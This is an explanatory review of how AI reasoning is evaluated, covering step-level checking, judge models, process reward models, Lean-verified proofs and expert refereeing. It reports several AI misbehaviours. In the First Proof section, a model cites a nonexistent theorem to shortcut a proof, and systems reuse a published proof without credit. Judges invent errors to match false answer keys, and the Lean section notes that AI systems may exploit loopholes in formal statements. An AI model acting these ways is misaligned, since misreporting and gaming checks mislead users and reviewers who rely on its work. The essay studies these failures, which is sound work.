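The theorem concerns learning from random examples and does not rule out exact learning by other means. György and colleagues prove that for one standard learning method, a well-chosen set of at most 82 examples would be enough to teach the rule for 20-bit numbers. A language model can also read the words "or over" in its instructions. Still, exactness is difficult to achieve. When György and colleagues trained a model to write out each deduction in simple logic problems, it reached 99.9% accuracy on problems from a generator it had not trained on.

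*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) describes a weaker guarantee for its method, Robust Logic, which chains together rules learned from examples. People presumably chain together rules they learned separately when they work out that Aristotle did not own a coffee machine, a question they have never studied. The chain is sound as long as the rules hold for the distribution of situations the system meets, including those it creates along the way. This guarantee would be enough for many uses, but it gives no protection if the distribution changes.

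Exact learning requires only that every answer be correct, so a lookup table with a correct entry for every possible input would satisfy it. The process matters because nobody can check all the answers. There are about 1.1 trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers, and questions in ordinary language are far more varied. György and colleagues concede that exactness is very hard to verify. They suggest starting from formal verification and interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks.

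### The case for judging by results

People normally judge each other's reasoning by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. *Language and Thought* (2025) applies a similar standard to AI. It counts a system as successful at general reasoning if the system regularly makes reasonably good inferences across a wide range of domains and goes beyond memorisation in doing so. It argues that large language models already meet this standard.

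Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning can be purely behavioural. A model can solve new problems by imitating a person thinking aloud, testing its intermediate results and correcting them, and they see no need to require understanding as well. They point out that people also use methods they have learned without grasping the principles behind them. They concede that this kind of reasoning is brittle and prone to errors of common sense.

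Varied tests make the case for judging a system by its results much stronger. Memorised answers don't help with new questions, a shortcut stops working when the tester removes the cue it relies on, and guessing rarely succeeds when there are thousands of possible answers. If a system passes all these tests, it matters little for the uses they cover that its mechanism may still be strange. Even Lawrence and Maasch's zombies fit this view. A further test could expose an imperfect zombie, because there must be some situation in which it behaves differently from a reasoner. A perfect zombie would answer every question as a reasoner would, so a user who wanted only answers would lose nothing by relying on it.

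Evidence against a model's reasoning often comes from its answers too. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a 2024 planning test that used blocks. When researchers replaced the names of the blocks and actions with nonsense words, the models of the time did much worse, although the logic was unchanged. The researchers found this weakness without looking inside the models.

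Testing can also estimate an upper limit on a system's error rate. If the system makes no errors on n randomly chosen cases, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below roughly 3/n. For 3,000 cases, that limit is about 0.1%.

### Where testing answers is not enough

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, answer the claim that results are enough with "sometimes yes, sometimes no". They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They say that testing is least dependable when conditions change, the important cases are rare, someone is attacking the system, or the stakes are high.

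The comparison of 20-bit numbers illustrates most of these problems. A sample of 3,000 random pairs has only about a 0.3% chance of including an equal pair, so the tester would probably find no errors and report a failure rate below 0.1%, which is true for random pairs. If equal pairs became common, or an attacker chose them deliberately, the same system would fail often. Higher stakes also require larger tests. A hospital that could tolerate only one dangerous error in a million doses would need about three million test cases without a failure, and even then the result would apply only to patients like those in the test.

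These examples show the limits of sampling, but they do not establish Lawrence and Maasch's broader claim that every field whose conclusions must match reality needs a valid process. They reason that an argument must be valid to be sound. But a system can reach a true conclusion by an invalid process. Mathematicians can check that every step of a model's proof is valid, whatever process the model used to find it.

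The case for examining the process is much stronger when no such check is available and the tests cannot cover the conditions of use. A tester who doesn't think of equal numbers won't include them in the test, but an engineer who reads the program and sees ">" where the rule requires "≥" will know what happens to equal numbers without testing any. The loan applicant has a different reason to care about the process, because even a perfect zombie could give a false account of why it rejected the application.

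Evaluators rarely have evidence about a language model's process that is as informative as a line of code. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that training on more reasoning traces will not give models the process they lack, because the traces do not record it. An evaluator who reads a trace to test a model's process may therefore be examining only another output.

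## Are the individual steps valid, and can a checker tell?

A reader can check the steps of a written argument without knowing whether the argument reflects how the model reached its answer. A student who learns from a model's solution needs its steps to be right, and so does an engineer who reuses its intermediate results. A correct final answer is little help to either, because the steps may still be wrong.

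### The first false step

A tester splits the trace into numbered steps, and an annotator reads from the top and marks the first step that is false or does not follow. Suppose a model works out the tax on an income of 30,000 when the first 10,000 is tax-free and the rate is 20%. Step 1 gives the taxable part as 21,000, and step 2 calculates 20% of 21,000 as 4,200. The arithmetic in step 2 is right but its result is wrong, so an annotator could defend either label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the solution up to a given step rather than the step alone, so a solution counts as sound until its first error and unsound from there on.

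The first false step in a solution is not always the one that makes the final answer wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators the example of a problem in which a body falls from a height R. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently, but step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The annotator should mark step 2, the first false step, because identifying it is easier and more reliable than judging which mistake caused the wrong answer.

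A checker, whether a person or a judge model, can miss an error, flag a sound solution, or notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong step. Balanced accuracy covers the first two of these failures:

balanced accuracy = (share of flawed solutions flagged + share of sound solutions passed) / 2.

In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97.2% of flawed physics solutions, the highest rate of any judge, but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 0.525. A checker that flagged every solution, or none, would score 0.5.

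ProcessBench, a widely used test of checkers, also takes location into account. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions it passes, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A checker with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 scores 0.64. One that passes everything scores 0, because the harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the aim is to balance sensitivity to errors against the tendency to flag correct reasoning.

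Finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested this on records of models using tools. The strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. One early mistake can make many later steps look wrong, which may make the first error harder to find.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas outcome-based training rewards only the final result. Developers use the scores to train other models or to choose the best of several solutions. Early process reward models learned from human labels. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 such labels on steps in mathematics solutions. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) credits that work with showing that training on step labels produces a better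 mathematical reasoner than training on outcomes alone.

ProcessBench followed in December 2024. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it contains solutions by various language models to problems from four sets of increasing difficulty, from school mathematics to olympiads. Each solution has a label that marks its first error or shows that it has none. A tester can turn step scores into a prediction by taking the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several process reward models did poorly on the harder problems.

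Having people label each step is expensive, so many developers generate the labels automatically. They have a language model continue the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 0.8. But a strong model can often recover from a false step, so the score partly measures the skill of the model that finishes the solution.

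Step labels still matter for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported that a model trained on substitute labels did very badly on ProcessBench, while the model with the best overall result had additional large-scale step supervision. *GPRM* (November 2026) still uses ProcessBench, along with PRMBench, which tests whether models can find every erroneous step, not just the first. PRMBench is built from PRM800K, so it is not a fair test of the many models trained on that dataset.

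Process reward models are much weaker outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tested them on logic and science problems and found that they failed to identify the errors, which they tended to overlook. General language models did better but tended to flag errors that were not there.

### Right answers with a false step

Yeadon and colleagues asked whether a judge model checks an argument better when given the correct answer. They had three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each write one numbered solution to each of 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, producing 237 solutions with no deliberately planted errors.

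Each solution received one label for its final answer and another for its first false step. A false claim counted even if the model later repaired it or never used it, but omitting a derivation or abandoning an approach did not. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side proposed which label.

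The physicists and the debating models agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of the solutions, and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs chose the same step 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. A checker's score for locating the exact step therefore depends considerably on whose labels it is compared with.

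In the final set, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. So about one in six of the 154 correct answers came with a false step. Most of these errors did little harm:

- Eight were in an exploratory branch or the model repaired them.
- Seven were in side remarks that the question did not require.
- Seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the requested result.
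- Two were substantive failures in the argument for the answer.

One of the two questions asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the parameters of a model of the instrument, including whether the last parameter in a group goes up or down. The AI model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the last parameter was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a list lie below 14. The AI model treated two of them as identical when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was still right.

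Only 2 of 154 correct answers (1.3%) therefore lacked a valid supporting argument. This is far below the roughly 30% of correct grids for which Mitchell's models did not state the intended rule, but the tasks are very different, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The 1.3% figure matters most to a user who needs only the conclusion, and the one-in-six figure to a student who copies out the whole solution.

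### What the answer key adds

Eight judge models then looked for errors under several conditions, including those in the table. The last row shows a rule that flags any solution whose final answer differs from the answer key.

| What the judge saw besides the solution | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions with the first error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
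| The answer, certified as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Rule that only compares final answers | 0.888 | 0% |

The certified answer helped the judges catch more errors, nearly all of them in solutions with a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. So there is no evidence that the certified answer helped on these solutions, nor firm evidence that it did harm. The instructions had warned the judges that a correct answer can follow a false step.

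The last row shows how misleading the overall score can be. The rule uses none of the reasoning and misses all 24 of those solutions, yet it outscores the best judge without the key, Claude Fable 5 (0.844).

Yeadon and colleagues then changed the answer key but not the solutions. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that those answers were the certified ones. The judges' flagging rate was 66 points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error without a key. Judges passed 55% of these cases when given the false key, compared with 1% when given the true key.

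The flagging rate for sound solutions also rose by 58 points when judges saw a wrong answer certified as correct. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, judges explained the mismatch by reporting a nonexistent error in the middle of the argument. Stronger judges were no less susceptible to false keys. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without an answer key, but only 19% with a false key that matched the solution's answer.

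A judge can reasonably trust a certified answer, because a mismatch with a reliable key is good evidence of an error somewhere in the solution. But of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the keys they used. On an uncorrected benchmark, if a model reproduced a faulty answer, the judge could approve its reasoning too.

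The result for the 24 solutions is the least certain part of the study. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of them, and the correct answers were available during labelling, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss. The experiment with false keys is much stronger evidence because it compares the same judge on the same solution. It supports testing judges without the key and separately reporting their performance on solutions with correct answers.

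The task was harder still when judges couldn't see the end of the solution. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 when they saw one step at a time, as they might if they had to stop a model before it acted. Each step also adds a chance of a false alarm, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently, will flag at least one step in 46% of sound twelve-step solutions.

### Planted flaws behind correct answers

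Solutions that reach the correct answer despite naturally occurring errors are rare, so Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) deliberately created flawed ones for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Their dataset, VAIR (valid answer, invalid reasoning), has 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Each keeps the correct answer but has one of four flaws: the question lacks a premise that the solution uses, the steps are out of order, an essential step is missing, or the solution asserts its conclusion in circular language.

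Nine reasoning models solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning flawless. Any grade below 3 for a VAIR solution counted as correct. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions with wrong answers. But OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2% of VAIR solutions, and GPT-5 only 51.6%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 83.4%.

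Sun, Yeo and colleagues gave 195 people similar tasks with only school-level problems. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the VAIR flaws, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 43 or more for GPT-5. They also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models produced more text when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems.

Although people had only a small gap between solving and grading, Fable 5 caught more of the flaws than they did, even though its set included harder problems. People also withheld full marks from 17% of sound solutions, so some of their successes on VAIR may reflect general strictness. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on sound and flawed solutions, was about 79% for people and at least 87% for Fable 5. The models do grade less well than they solve, but the gap is large partly because they solve almost every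 problem.

### The evidence for answer confirmation bias

Sun, Yeo and colleagues attribute the models' failures partly to answer confirmation bias, in which a judge works out the answer, finds that the solution's answer matches, and then checks the steps less strictly. They offer three kinds of evidence for this.

The first source of evidence is the judges' written traces. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stops after 20, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but concluded that the student had "internally used" the 15. Another language model sorted the judges' traces into types and found many such excuses for VAIR solutions but hardly any for solutions with wrong answers. Its labels matched a human annotator's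 about three-quarters of the time.

The second kind comes from the internal activity of four models with public weights. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on that activity, could tell sound solutions that the model accepted from flawed ones that it rejected, with about 89% accuracy in one model. It did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model accepted. Sun, Yeo and colleagues conclude that a correct answer corrupts the model's representation of validity. But the model's verdict was correct in every example used to train the probe, so the probe may have learned only to predict the verdict. A second probe, trained on all three groups, also failed on the flawed solutions that the model accepted, which suggests that the model's activity contained no easily readable sign of the flaws.

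For the third, they took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the model's internal activity at the final answer with its activity on a copy of the solution whose answer was one higher. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed. This shows that the answer influences the verdict, but not that the judge ignored the steps, because even a careful judge should reject a wrong final answer. The false-key experiment by Yeadon and colleagues avoids this problem because the solution never changes, and it also suggests that judges rely on the final answer.

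Process reward models had the same weakness. One with 7 billion parameters caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of VAIR solutions, and 49% of those with a missing step. The automatic labels may be the cause, because they mark an incomplete argument as good if a strong model can fill the gap and still reach the answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues also suspect that outcome-based training causes the bias in reasoning models, though they did not test this.

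### Are shuffled and omitted steps invalid?

What we can learn about checking from VAIR depends on whether its flaws are real. A missing premise clearly is a flaw. For example, if the question asks only how many students are doing homework, a solution that starts from a class of 24 relies on an invented number.

Shuffled steps are a less clear case. In one solution, the first line adds 22 hours to 11 hours, and the derivations of both numbers come later. This strictly violates step validity, but every line is true, and a reader can put them in order. GPT-5.4 remarked on the scrambled order and called it "not ideal", but gave full marks. The grading instructions included an example in which a scrambled solution earned only 1 out of 3, so the model detected the flaw but gave it less weight than the rubric required.

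Omitted steps are the hardest case, because every written argument leaves something out. Most adults can supply the missing 40 − 15 = 25 in Henry's journey, and under the physicists' rules that solution would contain no error. People in the VAIR study were close to chance on missing steps, which suggests that they did not share the dataset's standard either.

Even a circular solution can contain a valid step. In one, the reason given for 20 trucks is that doubling it to get the cars "completes the set of 60". GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks, which Sun, Yeo and colleagues count as a failure. The wording is pompous and the solution derives nothing, but substituting 20 back into the problem is a legitimate way to check the answer.

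Shuffled and missing steps account for 487 of the 1,001 solutions. A judge that accepted all of these and caught every other flaw would score 51%, about the same as GPT-5. The models did in fact do best on circular reasoning and worst on missing steps. The study is good evidence that a correct answer makes judges lenient, but weaker evidence that they cannot recognise invalid reasoning. A fairer test would state how large a gap the intended reader can fill.

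### Judges of whole proofs

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. Human refereeing and formal verification are the strictest ways to check a proof, but both are costly, so researchers increasingly use models as judges instead. Some studies find that even cheap models judge proofs adequately, while others find that the best models are far too lenient.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that a cheap judge agreed with human graders about as often as an expensive one. Each judge read an olympiad problem, a correct reference proof and a candidate proof that human experts had already graded. On 200 candidates, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. The grading cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and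 $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time, so both results are less impressive than the raw percentages suggest.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) investigated why the choice of judge matters so little. Six cheap judge configurations graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Six stronger configurations gave nearly the same scores.

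Lin removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. When judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, the reliability coefficient (1 means that the judges are interchangeable) was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose. Judges who rely on the same official answer will agree even when it is wrong, and no human graded the answers, so the experiment measures the judges' agreement but not their accuracy.

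When there is no reference, stronger models have more of an advantage. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, sometimes after inventing a missing argument and treating it as part of the proof, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with Henry's journey.

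Comparisons with experts on harder material show that judges are too lenient. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts spend more than 1,000 hours grading model-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The figures in Grayzel's study imply a rate of about 18% for GPT-OSS-120B and 10% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

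Differences between the proofs probably explain some of this difference. The experts in QEDBench passed two-thirds of its proofs, and they failed any proof with a serious gap, even if its outline was sound. Only about a third of the olympiad proofs passed, so more of the failures may have been easy to spot. The reference proofs must also have helped Grayzel's judges.

Overall pass rates can hide such errors. In QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%, because its errors partly cancelled. It passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. In complex analysis, some judges were stricter than the experts and marked proofs down for skipping routine steps.

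A stricter rubric did not solve the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, but the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded by the original rubric, so the correlation should have fallen further if the model had fully applied the new one, and it seems to have mostly ignored the instruction.

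Giving a fair mark is harder than deciding between pass and fail, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions, which experts then graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large differences most. Two experts reached 0.76, while every model tested stayed below 0.70. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no model exceeded 0.53.

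A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the solution. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 real high-school exam answers, again with a reference and a rubric. The best judge was off by two points or more on 26.3% of them, and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. On a sample of 50, two human graders never differed by that much. All four judges did better on model-written solutions to the same problems, so a judge that works well on model output may still be a poor choice for a school.

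The studies mostly agree when compared on the same question. With a trustworthy reference, a cheap judge is about as good as an expensive one at sorting olympiad proofs into passes and fails, though neither is necessarily as good as an expert. The cheap judge compares less well with the expensive one when there is no reference or when the mark has to reflect partial progress.

Better procedures can help. Naik and colleagues ran small models with several specialised prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable, which raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. One prompt they found useful for catching errors uses the model's habit of filling gaps to find them. It asks the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial. Grayzel found that requiring three cheap judges to agree gave the fewest false passes, but human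 graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs the judges accepted.

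## What does a checked proof establish, and what remains to be judged?

Judge models sometimes pass proofs that experts would fail. Proofs written in a formal language can be checked much more strictly. Several of the biggest AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks mathematics written as code). A proof that passes this check can still prove the wrong theorem, use earlier work without credit, or be so long that nobody understands it.

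### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof starts with a statement of the theorem, followed by commands called tactics, which might start an induction or simplify an equation. Lean expands the tactics into a complete record of the argument, with every use of a logical rule written out. A small program called the kernel then checks the record. For example, given a proof that every multiple of 4 is even and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, the kernel accepts the combination as a proof that 12 is even but rejects it as a proof that 14 is even.

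Only the kernel has to be correct. The tactics can have bugs and the author can be a language model that guesses, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof record they produce.

If a correct kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, but authors can add their own, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. They can also fill a gap with "sorry", which Lean records as an extra axiom. So a tester has to list the axioms that a proof depends on.

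### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant, and small conventions can change the statement's meaning. For example, functions in Lean must return a value for every input. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) do not include −2, so subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0. Division by zero also gives 0.

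These conventions are harmless if the person who writes the statement remembers them. In Lean, x = 0 satisfies 1/x = 0, so the kernel will accept a proof that some real number x satisfies this equation, although none does in ordinary mathematics. Conversely, the ordinary identity (a − b) + b = a fails for Lean's natural numbers, because with a = 3 and b = 5 the left side is 0 + 5 = 5. Rewarding an AI system for any proof the kernel accepts does nothing to discourage it from exploiting such loopholes.

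People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the original. *ProofLoom* (2026), a system that translates research on optimisation into Lean, includes a seven-point scale for this comparison. A formalisation that lacks the source's main result, or proves an unrelated one, scores 1 even if Lean's kernel accepts it. One with the wrong conclusion scores at most 3, and one that assumes a central step instead of proving it scores at most 5.

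Language models can do part of this audit. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol checked 98 items from mathematical projects three times each and always distinguished items that the Lean code covered at least partly from those it did not cover at all. It was less reliable at judging how much of an item the code covered. In all 22 of its errors, it labelled an item "partial" when the code either formalised it fully or only stated it.

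This work can easily fall behind. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean version also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is normally undefined but Lean requires it to have a value.

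On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things, which correspond to questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier.

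| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
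| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. Other mathematicians ruled out simpler tricks. A doctored copy of Mathlib could change what "zeta function" means, so *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) compares all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirms that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

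Only the first of the four questions needs a mathematician's judgement, and it concerns a few lines of code. Nobody has to read the other 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true.

The checked proof is much less useful to mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann Hypothesis is true than to those who want to know whether it is. Torres (2026) collected early reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. A 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of the release. It was written for people to read but had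 no certificate, and within hours readers using AI reported problems in it.

Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to Alpöge's proof. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright.

On 25 November a shortened proof of 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It is more than 200 times shorter, but at 40 lines a page it would still fill 1,900 pages of code. A shorter proof is not necessarily a clearer one. *Par for the Proof* (2026) tests AI agents that compress Lean proofs, and scores the results on length, compatibility and the computing effort Lean needs to check them. In one case the agents cut a proof's length from 291 to 39 and the checking effort by 93%, but neither figure measures whether a person can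 follow the argument.

### When the theorem is not quite the one announced

Fidelity is easy to judge for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a short statement of it that Alpöge did not write. It is harder to judge for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. But the claim that a particular object is Yang–Mills theory is complicated, and someone had to decide what would count as proving it.

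In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined that question and kept the proof materials private during its review. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

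The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Lean could not have detected this, because its kernel checks whether a lemma follows from the axioms, not who first thought of it.

Announcements can also be broader than the theorem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the AI found a smooth flow that develops a singularity when a smooth external force acts on it. Even a Lean-checked proof of this does not settle whether a singularity can develop without an external force.

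### First Proof: refereeing by experts

Many AI proofs are still written in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts have to referee them. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems in this way. Its first batch, in February 2026, had few controls. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. Some solutions in that batch were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

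In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages, and wrote down in advance how novel and difficult they thought each solution was. The organisers tried the problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, and none of the models solved any of them, so the test is harder than a random sample of unpublished problems would be.

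Between 28 May and 1 June 2026, four systems each got the ten problems once, with 24 hours to answer and no human help. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have its work checked. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. A solution with an error could get "minor revisions" if the referee would trust another expert to fix the error and would not need to see the correction.

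| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil passed six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five, at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. Ten problems are too few to show that either system is better. ProofCouncil also produced no answer to the sixth problem because of server errors, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed. Momus passed only one problem, but it had technical trouble too, so that result may understate what it can do.

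An answer could pass without being complete. The third problem asked which probabilities p satisfy a certain inequality. ProofCouncil ruled out most values above 1/3 and proved the inequality for two families of smaller values. The referees accepted this partial answer with minor revisions. The contributors' solution covered only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

The referees found that the systems tended to work out routine steps in great detail but give little detail on the hardest ones. For the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. The "proof" then took only a few lines, and a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the logic.

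Other solutions were correct but did not credit their source. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. Two of them never cited his paper, although ProofCouncil's solution followed it line by line in places and reused its labels. The referees thought that a journal would probably reject a human author's paper for this. All three solutions still passed, because the rules did not let referees rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations.

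The third batch fixed this by scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. It also gave wrong answers negative scores, so that submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong answer. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly, at a cost of $1,888, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, at $36. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none right.

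The June scores are therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can prove, and the Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs came even later. The complaints about writing and credit have persisted. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in the third batch had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

### Measuring the quality of correct proofs

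Thirty experts had to meet in person to grade each of these batches, which is too expensive for routine testing. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) try to measure some aspects of proof quality automatically. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 competition problems with known final answers. It compares two models on a problem only if both got the answer right and a judge model found their solutions complete, because wrong proofs can look elegant.

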